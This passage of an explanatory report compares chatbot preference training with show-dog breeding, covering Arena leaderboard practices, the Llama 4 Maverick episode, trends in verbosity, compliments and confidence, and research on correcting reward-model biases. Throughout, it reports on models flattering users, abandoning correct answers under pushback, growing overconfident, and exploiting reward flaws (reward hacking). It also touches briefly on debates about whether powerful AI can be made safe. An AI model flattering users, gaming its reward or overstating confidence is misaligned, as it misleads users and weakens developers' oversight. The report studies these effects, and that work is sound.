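Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. In LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the site said it planned improvements but disputed several claims. It pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, and said that any company could submit as many versions as the site had room for. The overlap means that the copies' scores didn't really differ, but a company still benefits from the noise if it publishes only the higher of two such scores.

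Testing on Arena also gives companies data to train on. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 30%. When they fine-tuned a model on different data mixtures, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of Arena-style prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its performance on other tasks improved little. The model may have learned voters' tastes, or just become familiar with the kinds of question they ask.

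### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, an experimental chat version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Arena. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd when Arena added it days later, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests.

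Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, used those contests to compare the two versions. They gave the public version the same prompts and asked a model judge which answer in each pair showed more of a trait. Their measure, strength, is equivalent to

strength = share of pairs where the model shows more of the trait − share where it shows less

The experimental version had a strength of 0.97 for verbosity, which means it was wordier than the public version in at least 97% of pairs. Its strength was 0.96 for bold and italic text and 0.95 for enthusiasm. It was slightly worse at following a requested output format, with a strength of −0.14.

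Style control, which adjusts for length and formatting, lowered the experimental version only from second to fifth, so length and formatting seem to explain only part of its lead over the public version. The rest could come from its tone, which the adjustment didn't cover, or from better answers. The 30-place gap also sounds larger than it was, because many models on the leaderboard had nearly equal scores.

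Meta produced an exaggerated model for a contest but released a different one, so this case doesn't show escalation in the models people use.

### Do voters prefer a cheerful tone?

Arena's 2025 analysis of tone supports the idea that enthusiasm helped Maverick. A language model sorted the tone of chatbots' answers into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. When Arena adjusted its rankings for tone and emojis as well as length and formatting, Grok-3 and the experimental version of Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose.

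The 64% is a raw win rate, so some of it may reflect which models wrote cheerful answers. A positive tone still helped in Arena's regression, which adjusts for which model wrote each answer. But a model's cheerful answers, like its longer ones, may also be its better ones, and Arena acknowledged that tone could be related to quality in ways it hadn't measured.

Voters didn't always prefer cheerful answers. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some users had asked the chatbot to insult them. A cheerful tone also differs from flattery, since a chatbot can cheerfully tell users they are wrong.

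### What Arena changed

After the Maverick episode, Arena said it was updating its policies. Under its current rules, Arena (2026) marks an unreleased model's score as preliminary until the public release. The model's developer must give Arena access to the model for at least 30 days and publicly commit to releasing it within two weeks of the score's publication. If the developer withdraws access early, Arena removes the model from the leaderboard until it can test the model again.

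These rules make it harder for a company to earn a high rank with a model it never releases to the public, but they don't stop it from testing several versions and releasing the one voters like best. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Publishing every score would at least let outsiders see how many versions a company had tried.

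Arena still turns votes into rankings with the Bradley–Terry model, and still lets companies test versions under codenames. In 2025 it said that it would extend its adjustment for tone to every leaderboard category. The adjustment makes a cheerful style count for less in the adjusted rankings, but it doesn't change how people vote or the data companies train on.

### Needless length from one release to the next

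If competition had caused escalation, newer models should have more of the favored traits than older ones. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* measures one such trait, excess length, with a benchmark called YapBench. Across 57 models with known release dates, newer models wrote slightly more needless text, but the correlation was only 0.21. Release date therefore accounts for about 4% of the variation between models, and with so few models the trend could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.12).

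A single trend line also hides changes of direction within each company. The table shows the median number of extra characters for several OpenAI models, from oldest to newest.

| Model | Unclear messages | Short factual questions | One-line coding tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-4 | 44 | 28 | 82 | 51 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 79 | 63 | 616 | 253 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 49 | 396 | 167 |
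| GPT-5 | 273 | 9 | 21 | 101 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 50 | 21 | 87 |

Needless length increased more than tenfold between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, then fell by about two thirds, so only the early models fit the idea of escalation well. The kind of excess also changed. GPT-4 Turbo added long explanations to one-line commands. GPT-5.2 rarely did that, but when a user typed only "42", it explained the number's role in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy* before asking what they meant.

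Average length also moved in both directions for other companies' models. It fell from 540 characters for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 226 for Gemini 3 Pro, but rose from 200 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 285 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Hidden reasoning and visible answers

Other data show much faster growth. According to DatologyAI's *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found in 2025 that the average length of responses to benchmark questions was growing about 2.2-fold a year for ordinary models and fivefold for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Reasoning models produced about eight times as many tokens as ordinary models.

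Unlike these figures, YapBench counts only the answer the user sees. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens of working before giving a one-line answer. For some models, turning on reasoning barely changed the excess length of the visible answer, which went from 112 characters to 121 for GPT-5.1 and from 97 to 99 for Claude Opus 4.5. For others it changed the excess a lot, sometimes by shortening the answer.

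Hidden reasoning can't explain the 2.2-fold growth among ordinary models, but training for correct answers could. Many benchmark questions are difficult, and models often do better on them by writing out more steps. Developers can reward correct answers to such questions automatically, so output could grow without anyone preferring longer answers. Epoch AI's trend is therefore weak evidence about preference judging.

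Essays are a better measure of visible length. Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, gave six newer models about a thousand prompts on each of four topics, reusing prompts that other researchers had given to six models in 2024. The newer group wrote much longer essays. On health misinformation, GPT-3.5 averaged roughly 300 words and GPT-5.4 Mini roughly 1,250, even though a 2,048-token limit cut off some of the newer model's essays. Claude Haiku's increase was much smaller, from about 870 words to about 950.

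This only partly supports claim (b), because Rudnicka and Juzek compared finished models, which differ in much more than preference training. It also doesn't settle claim (c), because a 1,250-word essay may be better than a 300-word one, but a user who asks for a one-line command doesn't need 600 characters of explanation.

### Length, confidence and compliments on everyday prompts

Findeis and colleagues gave ten models 500 prompts from Arena and compared each answer with GPT-4o's on several traits. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which answer showed more of each trait. In the table, a positive strength means the model showed more of the trait than GPT-4o. The two judges' verdicts largely matched on verbosity and compliments, so those columns show only Gemini's.

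| Model | More verbose | More confident, Gemini as judge | More confident, Claude as judge | Compliments the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | +0.23 | +0.13 | −0.18 | +0.20 |
| GPT-5.1-Chat | −0.85 | −0.12 | +0.44 | −0.10 |
| GPT-5.3-Chat | −0.58 | +0.01 | +0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.74 | +0.57 | +0.07 | +0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.38 | +0.41 | +0.39 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.59 | +0.48 | +0.27 | +0.03 |
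| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.26 | 0.00 | +0.13 | −0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.16 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.04 | +0.14 | +0.30 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.09 | +0.20 | +0.29 | −0.01 |

GPT-5-Chat was a little wordier than GPT-4o, but GPT-5.1-Chat was less wordy in at least 85% of comparisons. GPT-5.3-Chat reversed part of that change. A company can evidently reverse a trend in length within one release, which a breeder can't do in one litter because the offspring can inherit only what their parents carry.

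Compliments also became rarer. Gemini 2.5 Pro often praised the user's question, but Gemini 3 Pro did so about as often as GPT-4o, and by the latest releases all three companies' models were close to that level. The judges also looked for a less obvious kind of flattery, agreement with users' factual errors. They found almost no difference from GPT-4o, but few everyday prompts contain such errors.

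Confidence is harder to track, because the two judges disagreed about which OpenAI models sounded surer. Both agreed that the later Claude models sounded modestly surer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Those later models may have been right more often, so the increase doesn't establish overconfidence.

There is less evidence about models from late 2026. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, an October study, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) asked several models to write research papers of about 6,400 words. Given the titles and abstracts of 200 papers from 2019, GPT-4o averaged 1,473 words, GPT-5.6 Sol 8,453 and GPT-6 Sol 5,861. On a smaller set, Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 8,246 words and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 7,514. GPT-6 Sol came closest to the requested length and wrote much less than its predecessor, but a model that follows a length request well may still write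 too much when nobody specifies a length.

### A turn of phrase that kept spreading

Zamaraeva and colleagues focused on phrases that contrast a claim with a rejected alternative, such as "X rather than Y" and "not X but Y". They compared 4,744 papers on language processing from 2019 with 1,821 from 2026. "Rather than" rose from 0.13 to 0.99 uses per thousand words. "X, not Y" also increased sharply, while "not X but Y" rose only from 0.10 to 0.13.

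In papers written from 2019 titles and abstracts, GPT-4o used "rather than" 0.08 times per thousand words, about as often as the original authors. GPT-5.6 Sol used it 1.62 times and GPT-6 Sol 1.98 times, which suggests that the habit developed in OpenAI's models after GPT-4o. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 each used it about 0.7 times. Unlike needless length, the habit increased with each successive OpenAI model tested, although there were only three.

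Judges may have encouraged the use of "rather than". Zamaraeva and colleagues analyzed four public preference datasets, adjusting for answer length. In the two that people had judged, including the phrase multiplied an answer's odds of winning by 1.37 and 1.24. Between two otherwise equal answers, the one with the phrase would win 58% or 55% of the time. GPT-4o's choices in a third dataset slightly favored the phrase, and GPT-4's choices in the fourth didn't favor it.

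Four reward models also gave a sentence a higher score with its "rather than" clause than without it. Part of the increase came from a preference for longer text. But when a different clause of the same length replaced it, the original still scored higher about 70% of the time. The replacement changed the meaning as well as the form, so the original clause's meaning may explain its higher scores.

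The evidence against this explanation comes from Tülu 3 8B, an open model whose developers published versions from successive stages of training. The phrase was no more common after preference training than after supervised fine-tuning, so ordinary preference training doesn't always produce the habit. If judges' choices caused it in commercial models, they must have done so through data or methods that those companies haven't published.

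Judges of single answers can also easily miss how tiresome "rather than" becomes when a document uses it a dozen times, since one use may make an answer seem careful. Two of the researchers labeled uses of the phrase without knowing which papers they came from. One found about 12% of the 2026 uses annoying and 2% of the 2019 uses, and the other found about 8% and none. Because a 2026 paper contained eight uses on average, they estimated that about half of these papers had at least one that would annoy a given reader, and that nearly two thirds had one that would annoy at least one of the two. The two readers seldom agreed on which uses were annoying, and both had expected the newer papers to be worse.

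### Shared data and model judges

A habit can pass from one company's models to another's through published text. People may adopt a phrase from chatbots, or publish text that chatbots wrote, and later models learn from what they publish. Zamaraeva and colleagues expect this to happen with research papers but didn't test it.

Shared preference data can spread traits more directly. The Tülu 3 dataset contains 270,000 pairs of answers from 24 models, all judged by GPT-4o. Any developer who trains on it teaches a new model to produce the kinds of answers GPT-4o rated higher, so one judge can influence many models, much as one champion sire can influence many litters.

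A model judge may also have stronger stylistic preferences than people do. In a dataset that Findeis and colleagues analyzed, experts, ordinary raters and GPT-4 Turbo had all judged the same 10,000 pairs of answers. All of them tended to choose the wordier answer. The strength of this preference was 0.30 to 0.32 for experts, 0.37 for ordinary raters and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. Replacing experts with this model would increase the reward for length somewhat, but replacing ordinary raters would hardly change it.

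If model judges also prefer their own style, training on their choices would make other models more like them. Findeis and colleagues tested for a related bias by comparing trait labels from Gemini and Claude. On average, each judge gave its own company's models trait strengths about 0.02 higher than the other judge did, though the difference could reach 0.54 on individual traits. The judges were deciding which answer showed more of a trait, not which was better, so they may simply have interpreted some traits differently.

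A judge's preference for its own style wouldn't necessarily cause escalation. Models trained on the judge's choices should approach its style and stop there, as in the earlier example of judges that preferred 260-token answers. The traits would keep growing only if the judge preferred answers more extreme than its own, or if preferences shifted as each new model became the next judge.

Rudnicka and Juzek found that five of the six newer models had shifted in the same direction in their use of common words, toward more direct and argumentative writing. But so far, models haven't all converged on one style, and the newer ones still differed greatly. Claude Haiku 4.5 used more than 30,000 contractions per million words, while the lowest rate in the group was just over 1,200. It also began 46% of its essays with a safety disclaimer, compared with 0.2% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

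## Does correcting one exaggeration produce another?

Correcting one exaggeration can produce another. In one controlled experiment, a penalty on length shortened a small model's answers but also made the model less accurate and slightly more confident. Researchers who correct one trait rarely measure enough of the others to show how common such side effects are.

### Where developers can intervene

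Developers can correct a bias in the preference data, the reward model, its scores or the training objective.

Developers can balance the preference data so that longer answers win no more often than shorter ones (Singhal and colleagues). They can also add counterfactual pairs, which differ mainly in length or mainly in content (Kim and colleagues). *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kim's method raised a model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 19% with ordinary preference training to 37%. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues add examples that teach a reward model to separate the quality of an answer from any length the prompt asks for. Their method reduced length bias and helped models follow length instructions.

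*ODIN* (2024) uses a reward model that produces two scores, one for quality and one for length, trained so that their sum predicts which answer people chose. Training also increases the length score's correlation with length and reduces the quality score's. The developer then discards the length score. This almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length, while accuracy in predicting people's choices fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. When people had chosen the shorter answer, though, accuracy rose only from 39% to 45%, so the corrected reward model still got most of those pairs wrong. Eight college students compared models trained with *ODIN* to models trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty, and preferred the *ODIN* models at all three answer lengths tested.

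Calibration leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores afterwards. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, fit a curve to the scores and lengths of many answers, then calculate

corrected score = score − typical score for an answer of that length

Suppose 1,000-character answers typically score 3 and 500-character answers typically score 2. Subtracting the typical score for each length gives a long answer that scored 3.5 a corrected score of 0.5, and a short answer that scored 2.8 a corrected score of 0.8, so the short one wins. Across 33 reward models, this correction raised accuracy on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with known winners, by an average of 3.1 percentage points, with changes for individual models ranging from −1.0 to +9.2 points. The method relies on the assumption that quality doesn't depend on length, so if longer answers really are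 better on average, it also removes an advantage they deserve.

In the training objective, a developer can subtract a fixed amount for each token:

corrected score = score − α × length

where α sets the size of the penalty. Park and colleagues worked out how to include this term in DPO, where it gives more influence to pairs in which the shorter answer won. Their penalized models beat equally concise models trained under less pressure, as described earlier, but the result is less favorable when the pressure is the same. On summaries, at the highest pressure tested, the penalty lowered the win rate from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues considered this drop not statistically significant, while Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it was. The judge, GPT-4, tends to favor longer answers, which may explain some of the drop.

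An agreement penalty works similarly for flattery. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model agree more often with users' false beliefs. In the earlier example, compliments raised an answer's score by 0.28. By the same calculation, subtracting 0.28 from the score of every complimentary answer would keep the share of such answers at 50%, however large β was. Shapira and colleagues didn't test their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measure of agreement reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. Such a penalty needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and strong optimization may exploit the detector's mistakes.

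### Corrections that go too far

A correction can reverse a bias instead of removing it. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, comparing wrong answers of about 180 words with correct answers of about 170 words and with longer versions of those correct answers, at about 480 words. An unbiased model should choose the correct answer equally often at either length. An older model chose it much more often when it was long. Several newer models, trained on data curated to remove length bias, chose it less often when it was long, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above a wordy correct one.

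Correcting for length also left other biases in place. All five reward models favored plainly stated wrong answers over hedged correct ones. Their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure".

The paper's correction is to find a direction in the reward model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait, such as length or hedging, and remove it. This reduced both biases with little effect on general accuracy. It worked less well for agreement with users. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the model favored agreeing with the user between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing the direction for agreement reduced this error, but also made the model less likely to favor agreeing with users who were right, or had other drawbacks.

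### What happened when researchers penalized length

Lamparth and colleagues tested whether penalizing one trait, length, changes others. They trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO, a method that generates several answers to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Each answer's score was its rating from a public 8-billion-parameter reward model, minus a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They trained four copies of the model at each penalty level, for 600 steps.

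The researchers measured stated confidence and accuracy by asking each model 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and having it give the probability that each answer was right. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They measured sycophancy by how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it.

| | Before training | Trained without penalty | Trained with strongest penalty |
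|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, tokens | 192 | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and neither MMLU accuracy nor sycophancy changed significantly. But the model got many more trivia questions wrong while stating slightly higher confidence, and its confidence became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Training without a penalty caused none of these problems, so the penalty must have caused them.

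Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They suggest that the penalty discourages hedging, because hedging takes words, and that the reward model then rewards the more confident answers. But they didn't check whether this reward model favored confidence in these runs. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, and about four-fifths of that growth came from lower accuracy rather than higher confidence. It isn't clear why accuracy fell. MMLU may have been unaffected because it required only a single letter, which can't be shortened.

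The experiment used one small language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts. The four copies trained with the strongest penalty varied widely, with a 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy of 0.29 to 0.52. The weaker penalty clearly shortened answers, to 188 tokens, but the accompanying changes in confidence and accuracy were small enough to be due to chance. The strongest penalty made answers shorter than they had been before training, so a penalty that only kept answers from getting longer might do less harm.

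The pressure is hard to compare with the earlier examples. Lamparth and colleagues use β for the weight on distance from the starting model, which they set to 0.02. In this report, β is the inverse of that weight, which is 50. With β at 50, the strongest penalty would divide an answer's weight by about 55 for every extra token. The actual pressure was evidently much weaker, since training lasted only 600 steps and GRPO usually rescales the scores within each group.

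Some evidence also links length to flattery. Lamparth and colleagues reanalyzed 14,375 replies from Cheng and colleagues' data, all to people whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and the post, replies that endorsed the person's behavior were about 125 characters shorter. A length penalty might therefore favor endorsement, although sycophancy didn't rise significantly in the experiment. However, Lamparth and colleagues also cite work by Beigi and colleagues in which training a model to exploit either verbosity or sycophancy increased both. In a case like that, correcting one might reduce the other.

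### Why tests on fixed answers can miss the problem

Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. This shows how it scores those answers, but not what a language model will write after training on its scores, because that also depends on the language model.

Suppose a reward model adds 0.005 per token, as in the earlier example, and 0.009 per percentage point of stated confidence. A language model's answers average 200 tokens and 70% confidence, with standard deviations of 60 tokens and 10 points. If both traits follow bell curves, training changes the average confidence by

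β × (0.005 × covariance of confidence and length + 0.009 × variance of confidence)

Suppose also that the longer answers contain more hedging, so that confidence and length have a correlation of −0.3. Their covariance is then −0.3 × 60 × 10 = −180, and the two terms, −0.9 and +0.9, cancel, so training leaves confidence at 70%. If the developer removes the reward for length, which had been holding confidence down, only the +0.9 remains, and at β = 5 confidence rises to 74.5%.

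Suppose another language model has the same averages but no correlation between confidence and length. Its confidence rises to 74.5% at β = 5 with or without the correction. So the correction raises confidence in the first language model but doesn't affect it in the second. A test of the reward model on a fixed set of answers would give the same result in both cases, because both use the same reward model and correction.

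Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version of this. They construct four starting models and apply the same corrected reward model to each. Quality improves in two models and falls in the other two. In each pair, an unwanted trait also changes in one model but not the other. No score based only on a fixed set of answers can distinguish these four outcomes, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer.

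They also found a practical example when they retested Huang and colleagues' calibration on five reward models. Across all answers to a set of AlpacaEval prompts, the calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N only compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size grew slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, with four of the five corrected scores now favoring shorter answers. When the researchers used the corrected scores to pick the best of 64 answers, the picks beat the uncorrected ones with two reward models, lost with two and roughly tied with one. They used one setting for every reward model, so tuning might have helped. Some of them had also developed the competing method in *One Bias After Another*, which did better in this comparison.

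Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model for best-of-N sampling or a short training run, then measuring the resulting answers. Researchers should check whether true quality improved and whether other traits changed, including at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They should repeat this with at least two unrelated starting models and report how much the correction changes the spread of the reward scores, because halving every score has the same effect as halving β. Even then, the test can rule out a new exaggeration only in the traits it measures.

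None of the 30 papers on bias correction that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed reported enough to rule out substitution. Five showed lower quality in at least one setting, and for two of those the evidence came from the retest. Another twelve reported better answers but didn't measure enough other traits. None of the 30 measured confidence in the answers that training or selection produced. Many of these corrections may have worked well, but the published results don't rule out side effects.

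### Correlated response in breeding

Breeders have long known that selecting for one trait can change another. Geneticists call this a correlated response. It can happen when the same genes affect both traits, or when animals tend to inherit the genes for both together. The breeder's equation extends to this case:

change in second trait = selection differential × genetic covariance / variance of selected trait

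The selection differential and the variance refer to the trait that breeders select for. The genetic covariance measures how strongly inherited differences in the two traits vary together. If it is zero, selection on one trait doesn't shift the other, but if it is negative, selecting for more of one trait produces less of the other.

For example, dairy breeders selected for milk yield for decades, and genes for high yield tend to go with lower fertility. Royal and colleagues reported in *Declining fertility in dairy cattle* (2000) that the share of British dairy cows that became pregnant after their first insemination fell from 56% in 1975–82 to 40% in 1995–98. Feeding and farm management also changed over those years, so genetics probably explains only part of the decline. Breeders can counter a correlated response by selecting on an index that weights both yield and fertility.

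The equation and the calculation for length and confidence both use a covariance to predict a side effect. But in a language model, the link between traits comes from the answers it can produce and how the reward model scores them, not from genes. If a model's longer answers contain more hedging, penalizing length will tend to remove hedging too. A developer can weaken that link by adding short, hedged answers to the training examples, or change the reward for confidence directly, whereas a breeder has to work with the genetic variation in the herd.

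One exaggeration could also replace another in the show ring even if the two traits had no genetic link. If a revised breed standard set a minimum muzzle length, judges would still have to pick a winner, and they might start favoring heavier wrinkles or a larger head. A study of the new standard would need to measure those features as well as the muzzle.

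## Where does the comparison with breeding hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison holds best for judges, who in both cases see only part of what they are choosing. It is weaker for inheritance, because a developer can change a model directly, copy its traits into another model or go back to an old version.

### Earlier comparisons

People have mostly compared AI training to breeding in arguments about whether companies can make powerful AI safe. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare training to natural selection. Evolution selected people for having offspring, yet people use contraception, so training an AI toward a goal may not make the AI want it.

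In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) called animal breeding a better analogy for AI training than natural selection, because developers deliberately shape training. He thought humans bred to be friendly and to accept correction would quite likely have those traits throughout the current range of human behavior, and that the breeding might fail only far beyond current human abilities.

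A post on the forum LessWrong develops this argument in reply to the book. Breeders and developers both choose which behavior to reward and in what setting, and most dogs turned out friendly to people. The post also points out that breeders have to wait for a useful variation to appear, while gradient descent, the usual training method, calculates how to adjust each of a model's parameters. The writer expects this to make training better than breeding at removing unwanted behavior.

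A staff member at Yudkowsky's institute, giving a personal view, answered the breeding argument with the example of tigers. Their fur is bright orange, but their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so nothing selected against the color. Developers may likewise overlook traits that their tests don't detect. The staff member also said that breeders couldn't get the Bulldogs and Pugs they wanted without causing breathing problems.

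That remark is about as close as the debate comes to dog shows. You On AI Field Guide's *Training as Artificial Selection* compares developers to pigeon fanciers and attributes chatbots' flattery to preference comparisons, but it offers no measurements. *AI Is Not Trained It's Domesticated*, a short blog post, compares training for agreeableness to the taming of wolves. No one seems to have worked out a detailed comparison with show judging that covers the written standard, the ranking and the breeding from winners.

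Some experimental evidence supports the broader comparison with breeding. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that traits nobody had rewarded could spread during reinforcement learning in the way the Price equation describes. The paper compares them to the spotted coats and floppy ears of the foxes that Dmitry Belyaev bred only for tameness from 1959. The Price equation fits any kind of selection, so the result doesn't support the comparison with dog shows in particular.

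The table lists what breeding would lead us to expect on six further points.

| Point | Expectation from breeding | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|---|
| Inheritance | Learned habits don't pass to offspring | They can pass to later models |
| Reversal | Lost variation is hard to recover | Restoring a model is easy, but removing a habit from its successors can be hard |
| Cost | Judges don't limit a harm that others bear | Users reward flattery even when they may bear the harm |
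| Judging | A brief look favors what is easy to see | Agrees |
| Tests of work | Practical tests keep traits moderate | Probably only if the tests cover those traits |
| Written ideals | A vague ideal sets no limit | Agrees, but there is little evidence |

### Is a training run a kind of breeding?

Sam Ringer's post *Models Don't "Get Reward"* compares reinforcement learning to asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the rest. Eventually the dogs sit on command, though none ever got a biscuit. Ringer argues that reward determines which parameters survive training, and that a model doesn't necessarily want reward.

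Some readers thought rewarding a dog with a biscuit was a better comparison than breeding. One pointed out in reply to Ringer that training usually improves a single network, whereas breeding needs a population. A biscuit changes one dog's brain, much as an update changes one network. Another reader objected that a breeder doesn't need to know why a dog sits, while gradient descent uses the relationship between a model's parameters and its behavior.

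In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and the update is

change in parameters = step size × average of [(reward − average reward) × direction]

where each answer's direction is the change in parameters that most quickly makes that answer more probable. Suppose four answers get rewards of 3, 1, 1 and 1. The average is 1.5, so the update moves the parameters toward the first answer with a weight of 1.5 and away from each of the others with a weight of 0.5. All four adjustments go into the same network.

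The population in training consists of answers, so the covariance formula can describe both training and breeding even though training has no parents or litters. A population of models exists only when a company builds several versions and chooses one, as Meta did before releasing Llama 4. Choosing among versions is much more like choosing a sire than training is.

According to another reply to Ringer, training may not reach a model that would score highly, because it moves in small steps and the intermediate models may score badly. Breeding has a similar restriction, since every generation on the way to the ideal dog has to survive and reproduce.

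It is less clear whether using gradients makes exaggeration worse. *Genes did misalignment first* describes Oly Sourbut's work on when gradient descent and natural selection produce the same result. Evolution strategies, a training method closer to breeding, offer a way to compare the two in practice. They make many copies of a model, change each copy's parameters at random, score the copies and move the original toward the changes that scored well.

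*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) reports that evolution strategies were less prone than existing reinforcement learning methods to reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the reward. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* found that they also gave models broader coverage of reasoning problems than GRPO, the reinforcement learning method in Lamparth and colleagues' experiment. These results suggest that training with gradients may find a reward model's mistakes more readily than random variation does. If so, the precision that lets gradient training remove bad behavior could also make it more likely to exaggerate a judge's bias.

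But evolution strategies combine all the random changes into one model, so they are still quite different from mating two dogs. Researchers could train the same language model with both methods, using a reward model known to favor longer answers, and compare how long the answers become at the same reward.

### What passes to the next model

A puppy can inherit its father's short muzzle but not the tricks he learned. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) describes AI development as partly Lamarckian because later models can inherit learned improvements. Lamarck's old theory was that animals pass on what they acquire during their lives, and what AI models pass on can include bad habits.

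OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI later traced much of the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality for the chatbot. Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per answer as elsewhere. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward for the Nerdy style had tended to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins or gremlins.

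OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but mentions of goblins increased during training by nearly the same proportion without those instructions. OpenAI also found many examples containing the creatures in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, a later model. GPT-5.5 launched without a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

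OpenAI says the habit became even more common because some of the rewarded answers containing it became training examples. The evidence for this is circumstantial, because OpenAI didn't compare GPT-5.5 with a version trained on filtered examples. The reward also came from training for a personality, so the episode is better evidence about inheritance than about raters' tastes.

Models can also inherit from more than their direct predecessors. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, argue that AI developers share improvements so freely that lines of descent become tangled. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats training data, design features and fine-tuning objectives as the genetic material that models share. It is as if a breeder could give Pugs a trait from another kennel's Bulldog without mating the two.

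This freedom also weakens one of breeding's limits, because a developer can write an example of the desired answer and train the model on it. A breeder who wants a longer muzzle can't supply one that way. The Field Guide's article claims that a developer, like a breeder, can select only from behavior that a model already produces, however rarely. This is true of the reweighting formula, which leaves an answer with zero probability at zero, but not of training on written examples.

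### Going back

When a few sires father most of a breed, the breed loses genetic variation. Geneticists estimate the loss from the effective population size:

effective size = 4 × sires × dams / (sires + dams)

share of variation lost per generation = 1 / (2 × effective size)

With 100 unrelated sires and 100 unrelated dams mating at random, the effective population size is 200, and the breed loses about 5% of its genetic variation in 20 generations. With five sires and 200 dams, the effective population size is 19.5, and the breed loses about 40%. Some of the lost genes might have given puppies longer muzzles.

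Harris (2026) notes in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* that mutations are roughly reversible, so a mutation could in theory restore a lost gene. Breeders can't wait for that, so they may have to cross the breed with another. Frozen semen from an earlier champion is only a partial backup, because half of each puppy's genes would still come from a living mother.

A developer who has kept an old model's parameters can restore it exactly. OpenAI began doing this with GPT-4o three days after releasing the update that made it flatter users. The comparison with breeding fails here because it makes escalation in chatbots look more permanent than it needs to be.

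A habit that has spread across several models is harder to undo. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored goblin references and filtered them out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. Employees noticed the references at once when they tried the model in Codex, the company's coding tool, and OpenAI added an instruction telling it to avoid them. Users could restore the references by deleting that instruction.

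OpenAI could have returned to an older model, but it would have lost whatever else had improved since. Breeders who cross a Pug with a longer-muzzled dog have a similar problem, because the puppies also lose some features people wanted in a Pug.

### Who bears the cost

Boudry and Friederich quote Darwin's remark that "man selects only for his own good". A Pug with blocked airways suffers because of the face it was bred to have, while its breeder may win a title and its buyer gets the look they wanted. They have some reason to care, since a sick dog is upsetting and expensive to treat, but the dog bears most of the harm.

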